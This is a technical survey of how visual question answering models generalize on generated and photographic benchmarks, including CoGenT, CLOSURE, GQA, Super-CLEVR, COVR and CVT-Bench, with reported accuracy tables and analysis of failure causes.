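The program generator and executor fell from 96.6% to 73.7%, and NS-VQA, the best model in condition A, fell furthest. These overall scores include many questions that the new pairs barely affect. In their 2016 tests, Johnson and colleagues separated the questions by the object asked about. The attention model's accuracy on cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51% for colour and from 90% to 81% for material. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed.

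Johnson and colleagues did not find the result surprising. They point out that training without red cubes does not push a model to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape. In condition A, every red object is a cylinder or a sphere. A module that has learned "red" therefore gives the same result on every training image as one that has learned "red and not a cube", so nothing in training favours the first.

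Yi and colleagues traced NS-VQA's failure to the same cause. Its vision network had learned to identify shape partly by colour, so it misidentified the new cubes and cylinders. The rest of the system was unaffected, since it scored 99.7% in condition B when paired with a vision network trained on ordinary CLEVR images. They trained a separate network to recognise shapes from gray-scale images, which raised the score in condition B from 63.9% to 98.4% without any training on condition B.

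This repair depended on the fact that colour has no bearing on an object's shape, which the designers knew but the training data did not show. People also know this, because they have seen red boxes. CoGenT is therefore a good test of whether a model keeps colour and shape apart by default. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, since NS-VQA failed by running the right steps on the wrong list of objects.

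FiLM had kept the two apart to some extent. Let v(q) stand for all the γ and β values that it produces for a question q. Perez and colleagues replaced the values for an unfamiliar pair with a combination of familiar ones, for example

v(red cubes) = v(red spheres) + v(blue cubes) − v(blue spheres).

They could apply this to about a third of the questions in condition B, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The overall score rose to 78.8%.

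All the models learned the new pairs quickly from examples. After further training on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images from condition B, the program generator and executor scored 92.7% there, but its score in condition A fell to 76.1%. FiLM's scores changed similarly, because the models had replaced the old colour associations with the new ones. Yi and colleagues avoided this by training NS-VQA's vision network on images from both conditions, and NS-VQA then scored at least 99% in each.

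### Longer programs

Johnson and colleagues also divided CLEVR's question families by average program length, counting families that averaged below 16 operations as short and the rest as long. They trained models on short questions only, then trained them further on both kinds. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Short, before | Long, before | Short, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
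| Blind LSTM | 46.4 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 49.9 |
| Attention model with small network | 74.2 | 64.3 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| Program generator and executor | 95.9 | 55.3 | 95.6 | 77.8 |

The program generator and executor fell from 95.9% on short questions to 55.3% on long ones, less than seven points above a model that was not given the image. It also did worse than the attention model, which doesn't use programs. This counts against the main argument for programs, which is that they let a model recombine known operations in new ways.

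The main problem was the program generator, which had only ever written short programs and kept writing short ones. One question with 20 operations asked for a comparison with the red rubber spheres to the left of a cylinder. The generator wrote only 15 operations and used the cylinders themselves in the comparison. In the further training, Johnson and colleagues kept the executor fixed and trained only the program generator, without giving it any correct programs. Accuracy on long questions rose by 22.5 points, so the executor's modules could already answer more of these questions when given better programs. The remaining gap of 18 points could come from the generator or the executor.

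### Questions written by people

CoGenT and the test of longer programs still use sentences from CLEVR's templates. For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues instead showed CLEVR images to online workers and had them make up questions that a smart robot would struggle with. Each question had to have one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers. Three other workers answered each question, and the team dropped any question that most of them got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

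The scores below are percentages before and after further training on the human questions.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blind LSTM | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Attention model with small network | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Program generator and executor | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 57.4 | 81.5 |

The program generator and executor scored 54.0%, compared with about 95% on CLEVR's own questions. MAC and FiLM did only slightly better before further training. Human accuracy is high here because questions were kept only if at least two of three workers answered them correctly.

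Three kinds of difficulty contribute to the drop on CLEVR-Humans. Some questions differ from CLEVR's only in their vocabulary, such as "box" for a cube. Others use familiar words differently, since people don't mean "left" and "right" in CLEVR's strict geometrical sense. The rest need abilities that CLEVR never tests, such as recognising a reflection or imagining the scene with all the cubes removed. A low score on this last group doesn't show that a model failed to learn the reasoning CLEVR tests. CLEVR-Humans has no programs, so researchers can't separate the three groups automatically or locate failures as precisely as they can with CLEVR.

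The models differed more after further training. The program generator could learn that "box" means "cube", but it could only combine the operations it already had. "What color is the object with a unique shape?" has no good translation, because none of CLEVR's operations finds a unique shape. FiLM and MAC, which have no fixed list of operations, gained 19 and 24 points, while the program model gained 13. MAC correctly answered questions about which object differed in size from the others or was furthest forward.

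NS-VQA is the clearest example of how fixed operations limit a system. Its hand-written code gives it an advantage on CLEVR but restricts the questions it can answer. It was the best of the four systems on CLEVR, but on CLEVR-Humans it scored 67.8% after further training, well below MAC. Starting it with 18,000 CLEVR programs instead of 500 made no difference.

### CLOSURE: familiar parts in new sentences

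CLEVR-Humans changes many things at once. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) looked for questions that use only CLEVR's words and operations but that its generator could never have produced. The workshop version of the paper describes the gap in CLEVR's templates that leaves room for such questions. A CLEVR question can chain up to three spatial relations, such as "right of", and can combine them with "and", "or" or a comparison. But a same-attribute relation, such as "the same size as", appears only alone in a simple chain.

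CLOSURE fills this gap with seven tests, each of which uses a same-attribute relation where CLEVR allows only a spatial one. In the test names, "spa" stands for a spatial relation and "mat" (for "matching") for a same-attribute relation. The examples below use the earlier five-object scene, which contains, from left to right, a large red metal cube, a small red rubber sphere, a large blue rubber cylinder, a small blue metal cube and a small green rubber cube.

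| Test | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `embed_spa_mat` | Is there a sphere that is the same size as the metal cube right of the cylinder? | yes |
| `embed_mat_spa` | Is there a metal thing left of the cube that is the same color as the cylinder? | yes |
| `compare_mat` | There is another cube the same size as the green cube; does it have the same color as the cylinder? | yes |
| `compare_mat_spa` | There is another cube the same size as the green cube; does it have the same color as the rubber thing left of the cylinder? | no |
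| `and_mat_spa` | What color is the thing that is right of the sphere and is the same size as the green cube? | blue |
| `or_mat` | How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder? | 2 |
| `or_mat_spa` | How many things are metal things left of the sphere or cubes that are the same size as the green cube? | 2 |

Each test has 3,600 questions about ordinary CLEVR images from the validation set. The team also measured each model on baseline questions, the CLEVR questions most similar in structure to those in the test. For `or_mat`, a baseline question would be "How many things are spheres or cubes right of the cylinder?" If a model does well on the baseline and badly on the test, question length and general structure can't explain the difference.

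High counts are rare in CLEVR, so Bahdanau and colleagues allowed only 1, 2 and 3 as answers to counting questions, in both the tests and the baselines, and made the three equally common. They also extended CLEVR's check for degenerate questions to same-attribute relations; it originally covered only spatial relations.

The table gives the average accuracy over several training runs, with accuracy on the baseline questions in brackets. None of the models was trained on CLOSURE questions.

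| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| `embed_spa_mat` | 93.4 (98.5) | 99.0 (98.8) | 98.3 (100) |
| `embed_mat_spa` | 62.0 (98.5) | 76.8 (98.8) | 97.3 (100) |
| `compare_mat` | 66.2 (98.9) | 65.3 (99.2) | 96.1 (100) |
| `compare_mat_spa` | 65.8 (97.7) | 66.2 (98.9) | 95.4 (100) |
| `and_mat_spa` | 41.4 (96.1) | 63.7 (98.9) | 33.3 (100) |
| `or_mat` | 34.4 (91.0) | 75.2 (95.3) | 69.5 (100) |
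| `or_mat_spa` | 35.2 (75.0) | 70.4 (91.6) | 50.4 (100) |

With three equally common answers, guessing would score 33.3% on the two "or" tests, so FiLM's 34.4% on `or_mat` is barely better than chance. NS-VQA scored 69.5% on the same test, although it answered every baseline question correctly. The program generator was the only learned part of NS-VQA in this experiment, so all its errors came from translating questions into programs. It could express "the same size as" and "or" separately, but it often could not write a program that contained both.

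Accuracy varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. NS-VQA's accuracy on `or_mat` had a standard deviation of 28 points: some runs handled the new questions well and others hardly at all. Every run scored practically 100% on CLEVR itself, so CLEVR scores could not be used to distinguish the runs that had learned to combine these parts from the runs that had not. MAC's results also depended on details of the code. The original implementation scored 57.8% on `or_mat`, 17 points lower than the version in the table.

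Some of the errors may come from ambiguous wording. In the `or_mat` example, "that are the same size as the cylinder" can describe only the cubes or both the spheres and the cubes. CLOSURE's program uses the first reading and counts two objects, the small sphere and the large cube. On the second reading, only the large cube counts, so the answer is 1. CLEVR's own "or" questions have the same ambiguity, and the models had learned from thousands of examples which reading the generator uses. A model that treated "the same size as" like "right of" would have applied that reading here too. Still, choosing the other reading would be a forgivable mistake. The ambiguity can't explain the failures on `compare_mat`, whose sentences are clear.

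### Failures with the correct program

Bahdanau and colleagues could rule out language as a cause of errors in the models that run programs. They gave the executor from Johnson and colleagues' model the correct program for every question. If its modules had learned what the operations mean, it should have done as well on the tests as on the baselines.

It did worse on six of the seven tests. On `or_mat` it scored 44.8%, compared with 94.4% on the baseline questions. This is a more serious failure than a bad translation, because modules are meant to be recombined. The module for "the same size as" had learned to produce output that worked for the modules that usually came after it, and the module for "or" had never been one of them.

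Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules were passing each other too much information. Each module outputs a full grid with many numbers in every cell, so two modules could develop an encoding that works only between them. The team designed a replacement, Vector-NMN, whose modules pass on only the highest value of each feature map, which makes a short list of numbers instead of a grid. Each module can also use the image directly.

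| Test | Original modules, correct program | Vector-NMN, correct program |
|---|---|---|
| `embed_spa_mat` | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| `embed_mat_spa` | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| `compare_mat` | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| `compare_mat_spa` | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| `and_mat_spa` | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| `or_mat` | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| `or_mat_spa` | 47.9 | 88.6 |

Vector-NMN came close to its baseline scores on every test except `and_mat_spa`, where it was 12 points short. The team checked which change was responsible. Giving the original modules access to the image was not enough, and neither was having them share most of their weights while still passing on grids. Passing on a short list of numbers instead of a grid seems to have made the difference, which supports the suspicion about private codes.

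The two kinds of module score 97.9% and 98.0% on ordinary CLEVR questions, so the benchmark gave researchers no reason to prefer the design that generalizes much better. Vector-NMN also solves only part of the problem, since its score on `or_mat` fell from 91.5% to 64.9% when it had to rely on programs from a learned generator.

### Recovery after 36 examples

Bahdanau and colleagues then trained three of the models further, adding 36 example questions from each test to the CLEVR training data. They repeated these 252 new questions 300 times so that the 700,000 original ones would not swamp them.

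With programs for the new examples, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. When it had to find the programs by trial and error from the answers, it scored at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on `and_mat_spa`. The program generator assigned such a low probability to the right kind of program for those questions that it never generated one, and so never received a reward for it. Vector-NMN with a learned generator showed the same pattern.

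MAC, which does not have to find programs, improved from 63.7% to 93.0% on `and_mat_spa`. On the two comparison tests it reached 80.7% and 83.3%, still more than 15 points below its baselines, and its accuracy again varied widely between runs.

The quick recovery suggests that the models already had most of what they needed. NS-VQA already had the operations, and a few dozen examples were enough to connect them to the new sentences. But the models had to see examples of each new combination, whereas someone who understands "the same size as" and "or" doesn't need 36 examples of the two together. Learning the parts separately is meant to make such examples unnecessary.

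### Why a module network succeeded on SQOOP

In an earlier study, *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) had drawn a more favorable conclusion about module networks. They tested the networks on SQOOP, a generated dataset much simpler than CLEVR. Each image shows five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one of them is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there an A left of a B?" There are 36 characters and four relations, which makes 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

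The questions have few shortcuts. Both characters named in the question are always in the image. The image also contains a character that would make the answer "yes" if the question named it instead of the first, and one that would do the same if named instead of the second. A model therefore has to locate the right pair.

In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, such as A with B, in all four relations. The model trains on 144 of the 5,040 questions, with about 7,000 images for each, and is tested on the other 4,896. It could score perfectly in training by learning what "A with B" looks like as a unit, much as a model in CoGenT can learn "red and not a cube".

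| Model | Errors when trained on all pairs | Errors when trained on one partner each |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | under 1% | 34.7% |
| MAC | under 1% | 13.7% |

Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. MAC's runs again differed, and three of the 15 got almost everything right. In those three, one cell attended to the first character in the question and another to the second.

A module network arranged as a tree solved every version of SQOOP. One module receives the first character and the image, another receives the second character and the image, and a third combines their outputs according to the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues found that module networks arranged in a chain did not solve the hardest version, and that networks that had to learn their own arrangement often did not learn the tree. The tree network therefore succeeded partly because the people who arranged it already knew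 how the questions were built.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) repeated the comparison and again found that module networks generalized better than FiLM and MAC. It notes that the comparison isn't direct, because the module networks received the best arrangement while the other models had to work from the question. With images of only two characters, FiLM generalized better than it did with images of five, and MAC generalized worse, so the ranking of such models depends partly on the pictures.

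The SQOOP and CLOSURE results seem to conflict, because tree-shaped networks of much the same modules generalized perfectly on SQOOP but failed on CLOSURE even with correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues leave the cause open, but one difference between the tests may explain it. SQOOP's new questions contain new pairs of characters, but the tree always has the same three places, and the module that combines the outputs has received every character's output during training. In CLOSURE, the output of "the same size as" goes to a module that received nothing like it during training. A network can therefore pass SQOOP's test if each place in the tree works with every word that belongs there, while CLOSURE also requires modules to work in places where they were not trained.

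## What changes when the method is applied to richer scenes and photographs?

CLEVR's labels are exact, but its scenes are simple. Some researchers have extended the method by rendering more complicated objects, which keeps the labels exact. Others use photographs, but people have to write down what each picture contains before a program can generate questions about it.

### Programs for photographs

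GQA is the main attempt to combine CLEVR's programs with photographs. Hudson and Manning started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with scene graphs, in which online workers had listed the objects in each photograph with their attributes and relations. The workers used their own words, so one kind of object could have several names. Hudson and Manning corrected the spelling, merged synonyms and dropped rare terms, which left a vocabulary of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They deleted relations that would sound odd in a question, such as "woman in shirt", and added others that they could compute, such as which of two objects is further left.

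The generator then fills in 524 sentence patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of them by hand and derived the other 274 from questions in VQA v1. Each pattern has a program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", it is:

`select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color`

A pattern doesn't fix the length of a question, because "the apple" can become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". In total, the generator produced 22,669,678 questions about 113,018 photographs. Most of the questions need two or three steps.

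A description has to identify one object without giving away the answer. The generator avoids "What color is the red apple?" and "Which dessert sits besides the apple to the left of the cake?", whose answer is the cake. It doesn't ask what is on a table, because there are usually several things on it. When a question asks about something false, the generator chooses a believable decoy. If a girl is eating cake, it may ask whether she is eating ice cream. A hand-made list excludes decoys that are too close to the truth, such as orange for pink.

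CLEVR's `unique` operation can rely on the scene graph to list every object, but Visual Genome's workers left some objects out of its scene graphs. Hudson and Manning therefore checked for a second apple before letting a question refer to "the apple", using object detectors set to report even doubtful detections.

### Smoothing the answers

World knowledge made the raw questions easy to guess. Hudson and Manning put the questions into broad groups by type of answer, such as all questions about colour, and into narrow groups that also take account of the subject, such as the colour of apples. They smoothed the broad groups first and then the narrow ones, in the same way:

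1. Rank the group's answers from most to least common.
2. Compare the most common answer with all the others together. If it is more than b times as frequent, discard some of its questions at random.
3. Compare the top two answers with the rest in the same way, then the top three, and so on down the list.
4. Throughout, keep the ratio between each answer and the next one within fixed limits, so that the ranking never changes.

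Suppose a group has 900 red apples, 80 green and 20 yellow, and b is 4. There are 100 green and yellow apples together, so the red ones are cut to 400. Red and green together can then be at most 4 × 20 = 80. Cutting both in proportion would leave 67 red and 13 green, but the fourth rule forbids making green rarer than yellow. If each answer may be at most four fifths as common as the one before it, 55 red, 25 green and 20 yellow would meet all the limits. Always guessing "red" would be right 90% of the time before smoothing and 55% after.

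CLEVR uses rejection sampling to give each answer an equal share, which here would mean keeping 60 of the 1,000 questions. Hudson and Manning also wanted to preserve real-world tendencies, so they kept red as the most common colour for apples. Their smoothing raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 72%. After they selected further by question type and removed near-duplicates, 1.7 million questions remained.

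This compromise leaves hints in the dataset. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) divided the entropy of each narrow group by its maximum possible value, so that 1 means all answers are equally frequent. Groups below 0.9 contain 51,045 of the 132,062 questions in the balanced validation set, or 39%. Within these groups, the paper classed an answer as rare if it was at most 1.2 times as frequent as the group's average answer, and as common otherwise. A blind LSTM scored 34.8% on common answers and 24.0% on rare ones. LXMERT, pre-trained on about nine million image-text pairs, scored 57.7% and 49.8%.

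The gap nearly disappeared for a model that received the annotated objects instead of the picture. This suggests that models fall back on the usual answer mainly when they can't make out the object.

### Accuracy and consistency

Hudson and Manning's scores are far below those on CLEVR.

| | All questions | Open questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the narrow group | 31.3 | 17.0 | 54.3 |
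| Blind LSTM | 41.1 | 22.7 | 68.7 |
| LSTM with image features | 46.6 | 31.8 | 74.6 |
| Bottom-up attention (winner of the 2017 VQA challenge) | 49.7 | 34.8 | 78.7 |
| MAC | 54.1 | 38.9 | 81.6 |
| People | 89.3 | 87.4 | 98.4 |

MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR, about 52 points more than the blind LSTM, but its lead on GQA is 13 points. MAC's accuracy on GQA rose from 53.8% to 59.7% when it received the questions as programs instead of sentences, so language explains some of the difficulty.

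The last column uses the programs in a new way. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", then the plate must be to the right of the apple. Hudson and Manning defined which types of question follow from which others, so that code can find all such cases. Let Q be the set of questions a model answers correctly, and E_q the questions whose answers follow from question q and its answer. Then

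consistency = (1/|Q|) × Σ_{q in Q} (share of E_q that the model answers correctly).

A check like this could have shown how often FiLM contradicted its own counts on CLEVR. MAC gets almost one in five of these follow-up questions wrong, compared with about one in sixty for people.

The score tends to rise with accuracy. A blind LSTM gets 68.7% on it, and MAC leads the LSTM by 13 points on both measures. Apart from a baseline given only the image, the models rank in the same order on both.

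Some human errors on GQA may come from wrong or ambiguous labels. People answer 91.2% of its binary questions correctly, but 98.4% of the questions whose answers follow from one they got right. Their errors must therefore cluster around certain objects or pictures. A bad label would cause such clustering because it would affect every question about the same object, whereas careless mistakes would be spread more evenly.

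Hudson and Manning also tested whether training on generated questions helps with questions written by people. MAC trained on GQA scored 52.1% on VQA, and 60.5% after further training on VQA. MAC trained on VQA alone scored 68.3%, and a simple LSTM with image features scored 51.6%. They conclude that GQA "can serve as a good proxy for human-like questions". The 52.1% is only about eight points above the score of a blind LSTM trained on VQA v2, but that training let the LSTM learn the dataset's hints. GQA's vocabulary also covers only 70.6% of VQA's answers, so MAC trained only on GQA could not give many of the correct answers.

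MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA and 46.5% after further training. The first score is lower than that of GQA's baseline LSTM, which receives the question but not the image. Hudson and Manning classify 52% of GQA's questions as compositional, compared with 3% of VQA's, so a model trained on VQA gets few examples that require combining steps.

### How many labels are wrong?

Two teams checked samples of GQA by hand. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) found that 9 of 100 randomly chosen questions had wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 14.6% for the error rate. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (Luo, Sampat and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 600 questions from GQA's balanced version and sorted the problems by type.

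| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A synonym or more general word is also correct | 9.1% |
| Several answers are correct | 7.0% |
| The label is wrong | 6.7% |
| The description fits several objects | 5.8% |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3% |
| The singular or plural is also correct | 1.0% |

A third of the sampled questions had a problem, assuming none had two. CLEVR prevents most of these problems with its short list of answers and its checks on descriptions and visibility. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, and its programs can't detect a second person whom no annotator recorded.

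Some of these problems cause good answers to be marked wrong. The label for "Who is holding the bat?" is "batter", so a model that answers "batsman" gets no credit. When Luo and colleagues gave credit for automatically collected alternative answers, LXMERT's score rose from 60.06% to 64.55%.

The error rate in GQA's labels is not enough to support Roger and colleagues' argument that two models within three points of each other may be equally good. Both models are scored against the same wrong labels, which would normally shrink a real difference between them rather than create a false one. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if one model has learned the annotators' habits from the training questions, because it will then gain points for repeating their mistakes.

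### Which differences cause the drop?

GQA differs from CLEVR in its pictures, vocabulary, wording and label quality, so a lower score doesn't show which difference is responsible. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2021) studies the drop in accuracy from CLEVR to GQA using NSCL, a model that runs programs on a list of detected objects and learns what each concept looks like. NSCL scores 98.9% on CLEVR and 47.0% on GQA. The paper identifies two main obstacles: words such as "man" and "white" are far more common in GQA than "eraser" and "pink", and many questions contain unnecessary details. In "What is the little boy doing?", for example, the word "boy" may be enough to find him.

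NSCL had learned to rely on the noun and neglect the rest of the question. Asked whether there was a bag that was not black, it found a black bag and answered "yes". When the team let the model learn how much weight to give each concept and step, its score rose to 56.1%. This was a large improvement, but it recovered only 9 of the 52 points that NSCL lost between CLEVR and GQA. The model also had to recognise 1,313 classes of object and 622 attributes in GQA, compared with 19 concepts in CLEVR, so poor recognition probably accounts for much of the remaining loss.

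Much the same team then built Super-CLEVR to change one difference at a time. It replaces CLEVR's shapes with 21 models of cars, buses, aeroplanes, motorbikes and bicycles. The vehicles have parts that can differ in colour, so a blue car can have a red wheel. Li and colleagues varied four factors:

- **Visual complexity:** vehicles are plain, have parts with different attributes, or also have textures such as dots and stripes. The layout and questions stay the same.
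- **Redundancy:** questions have no unnecessary details, some unnecessary attributes as in CLEVR, or every possible attribute and relation.
- **Distribution of concepts:** the i-th most common colour, material or shape has a frequency proportional to a^(−i). With a = 1 all are equally common. With a = 2 the most common of the eight colours is 128 times as frequent as the rarest.
- **Combinations:** colours are independent of shapes, or certain vehicles tend to have certain colours.

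Each version has 30,000 images. The team trained models on one version and tested them on the others. The table gives the average relative loss in percent, where the relative loss is (a − b)/a if accuracy falls from a to b. The formula differs slightly for the distribution of concepts. mDETR is an object detector pre-trained on 1.3 million pairs of images and text. The last model is a version of NS-VQA that uses its vision network's confidence about each object.

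| Model | Accuracy, default version | Visual complexity | Redundancy | Distribution | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 53.3 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| mDETR | 82.4 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 9.5 |
| NSCL | 89.1 | 15.6 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| NS-VQA | 92.8 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 11.4 |
| NS-VQA with probabilities | 95.8 | 12.9 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 7.0 |

Unnecessary details in the questions hardly affect the three models that run programs. mDETR, trained on questions with every possible detail, scored 90.4% on such questions but 66.3% on questions with no unnecessary details. The program models lose more accuracy when the pictures change. FiLM loses little, but that is less impressive because it started at only 53.3%.

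All five models lose the most accuracy when some concepts appear less often than others, and an ordinary test can miss this loss. NSCL scored 91.1% when trained and tested on the most uneven version of the data, but the same model scored about 61% on scenes made up of the rare concepts.

Li and colleagues then checked one of these findings on photographs. They removed redundant steps from GQA's programs, generated new questions from the shortened programs, and measured how much accuracy the models lost. mDETR lost 14.6 points, NS-VQA 7.0 and NSCL 2.6, which the team considers consistent with their Super-CLEVR results.

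On GQA, as on Super-CLEVR, mDETR depends more on redundant wording than NS-VQA does, but the difference is much smaller. mDETR lost about 24% of its initial 61.7% accuracy on GQA, and NS-VQA lost about 18% of its initial 39.6%. On Super-CLEVR the corresponding losses were 19% and 2%. NS-VQA is also ten points more accurate than mDETR on Super-CLEVR but 22 points less accurate on GQA. Anyone who used Super-CLEVR accuracy to choose between them for photographs would have picked the wrong model, although the Super-CLEVR results would have correctly identified which one depends more on redundant wording.

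### New combinations in photographs

CoGenT and CLOSURE tested new combinations only on rendered scenes. *COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) extended such tests to photographs. GQA was too uniform for this, with only 79 different programs once the names of objects, attributes and relations are removed, compared with 640 in COVR. Each of COVR's roughly 262,000 questions concerns up to five photographs, which allows questions with "all", "no" and "at least two images".

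The generator starts with part of a scene graph, such as "a man catching a frisbee and wearing jeans", and looks for distractors, which are photographs that differ in one or two details, such as a woman catching a frisbee in jeans. Without them, a model could just look for the only man. They serve the same purpose as CLEVR's check for degenerate questions. VisualBERT, a pre-trained model of images and text, scored 67.6% after training with these distractors and 56.9% after training with random photographs.

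Missing annotations are a particular problem here because a distractor containing an unrecorded man in jeans would be a second correct match. Bogin and colleagues trained a network to spot such cases, but the workers who checked the validation and test questions still rejected 17% of them. In a sample of 40 rejected questions, missing annotations had caused 53% of the errors and incorrect annotations 17%. The team removed the rejected questions, but nobody checked the training questions this way, so they presumably still contain many of the same errors.

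To measure generalization, the team compared three versions of VisualBERT: one given only the text, one trained without the combination being tested, and one trained with it. The generalization score is the fraction of the performance gap between the first and third versions that the second closes.

| New in the test | Text only | Combination withheld | Combination included | Generalization score |
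|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of words never seen in the same question | 47.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 93% |
| Counting things with an attribute ("There are 3 black dogs") | 41.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 82% |
| New program structures | 43.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 32% |
| "All" with a longer description ("All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black") | 50.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 | 26% |
| Questions such as "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?" | 49.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | below zero |

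The model probably scored 0.0% because it replied with a colour instead of "yes" or "no", having seen similar sentences that offered a choice, such as "dark or tan". Poor visual recognition can't explain the score, because guessing "yes" or "no" would get about 50%.

VisualBERT scored 70% or lower in 10 of COVR's 21 tests. As in CLOSURE, the model did poorly when familiar operations appeared in new arrangements, so this weakness is not limited to rendered shapes. New pairs of words caused little trouble, unlike the new pairs of colour and shape in CoGenT. But VisualBERT had already been trained on many pictures, and COVR withheld only 65 pairs at a time, while CoGenT withheld half of all colours for every cube and cylinder.

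### Do models rank the same on rendered and real scenes?

*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli et al., 2026) tested five vision-language models with the same kinds of question about 100 CLEVR scenes and 100 real rooms, 11,833 questions in all. A model sees a scene from one viewpoint and has to say where two objects would be relative to each other from another, for example after the camera has moved 90 degrees around the scene. More than one relation can hold, such as "left" and "in front", so the benchmark scored answers with F1, which penalises both missing and extra relations. It also checked whether a single arrangement of the objects could make all of a model's answers about a scene true.

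| Model | F1, CLEVR | F1, rooms | Possible arrangement, CLEVR | Possible arrangement, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 82.9 | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 61.6 | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 62.8 | 9% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 8% | 5% |

The first two models rank the same in the rooms as on CLEVR. The other three finish in reverse order, but their scores are within 2.3 points of each other on CLEVR and 1.3 in the rooms, so their order means little. In this comparison, then, CLEVR scenes separate the strong models from the weak ones but can't show which of two models is better when they differ by only a point or two.

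The pattern of failures is more similar across the two kinds of scene than the scores are. In both, accuracy is lowest after a quarter turn, which swaps left and right with front and behind, and partly recovers after a half turn, which only reverses each pair. When the team put many scenes into one prompt, average F1 across all forms of input fell from 82.1 to 61.3 on CLEVR and from 73.7 to 53.9 in the rooms.

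Absolute scores on CLEVR do not carry over to real rooms. On a small matched set, people scored 84.9 on CLEVR and 81.8 in the rooms, while the models averaged 79.9 and 70.7. The models trailed people by five points on CLEVR and eleven in the rooms, so CLEVR alone would understate the gap. These results suggest that real rooms are harder mainly for models, though the human figures come from three annotators and three scenes of each kind.

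A comparison with more models gave similar results. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can document physical work, asked 22 models three questions about both synthetic and real pictures. The rank correlation between models' results on the two kinds of picture, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.79 for naming the visible side of a car, 0.68 for reading a gap on a tape measure and 0.63 for judging the severity of damage. The real sets were small, with only 59 photographs of damage, so chance will have lowered these figures somewhat. *BYO-Eval* (2025) matched its pictures most closely, by rebuilding synthetic chess scenes with real pieces. Most models' counts of one to eight pieces agreed well between the two versions.

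*What's in Common?* (2025), which tests reasoning across several scenes, found that synthetic images were generally more difficult for models than photographs of similar complexity. Its synthetic scenes have backgrounds such as green marble and objects in unusual proportions, including a rubber duck the size of a remote control. The study suggests that such images may differ from those the models were trained on, which could make them less familiar than photographs.

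## Can generated scenes separate seeing from reasoning in current models?

Johnson and colleagues filled CLEVR with plain shapes in eight colours so that recognising the objects would be easy and most errors would come from reasoning. That was reasonable to expect of models trained on 70,000 CLEVR images. Vision-language models learn mainly from other data, and most developers don't train them specifically to recognise CLEVR's objects. Such a model may fail a CLEVR question because it can't recognise the objects, can't carry out the reasoning steps, or can't do both at once.

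### A current model on CLEVR's own questions

In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested InternVL2.5, an open-weight vision-language model from 2024, on the original questions without first training it on them. They compared it with their own system, also called NePTune, in which a language model turns the question into a Python program and an object detector finds the objects. InternVL2.5 then answers only small questions, such as whether the object in a red box is blue, and the program combines the answers. The scores below are percentages, with Johnson and colleagues' human scores for comparison.

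| Question type | People | InternVL2.5 | NePTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 96.6 | 87.1 | 93.2 |
| Count | 86.7 | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| Compare two numbers | 86.5 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Query an attribute | 95.0 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| Compare two attributes | 96.0 | 98.6 | 91.9 |
| All questions | 92.6 | 90.3 | 92.7 |

InternVL2.5 names and compares attributes slightly better than people do, so it evidently has little trouble seeing what a single CLEVR object looks like. Its weakness is counting, where it scores 12 points below people. NePTune eliminates this gap, but it takes over both finding the objects and counting them, so the improvement could come from either.

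No leading model of 2026 seems to have a published score on the original CLEVR questions. The closest result is from CVT-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2 on questions about how CLEVR scenes would look from another viewpoint.

### The same question in pictures and in words

The standard way to separate seeing from reasoning is to ask each question twice, once with the image and once with the scene written out as text. A generator makes this easy because the scene graph already lists every object. For the five-object scene used in earlier examples, the text would list a large red metal cube, a small red rubber sphere and the other three objects, with their positions.

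| With the image | With the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The model can see what it needs and reason about it. |
| wrong | right | The model can do the reasoning but did not get the information from the image, or could not use it there. |
| wrong | wrong | The model can't do the reasoning. How well it sees remains unknown. |
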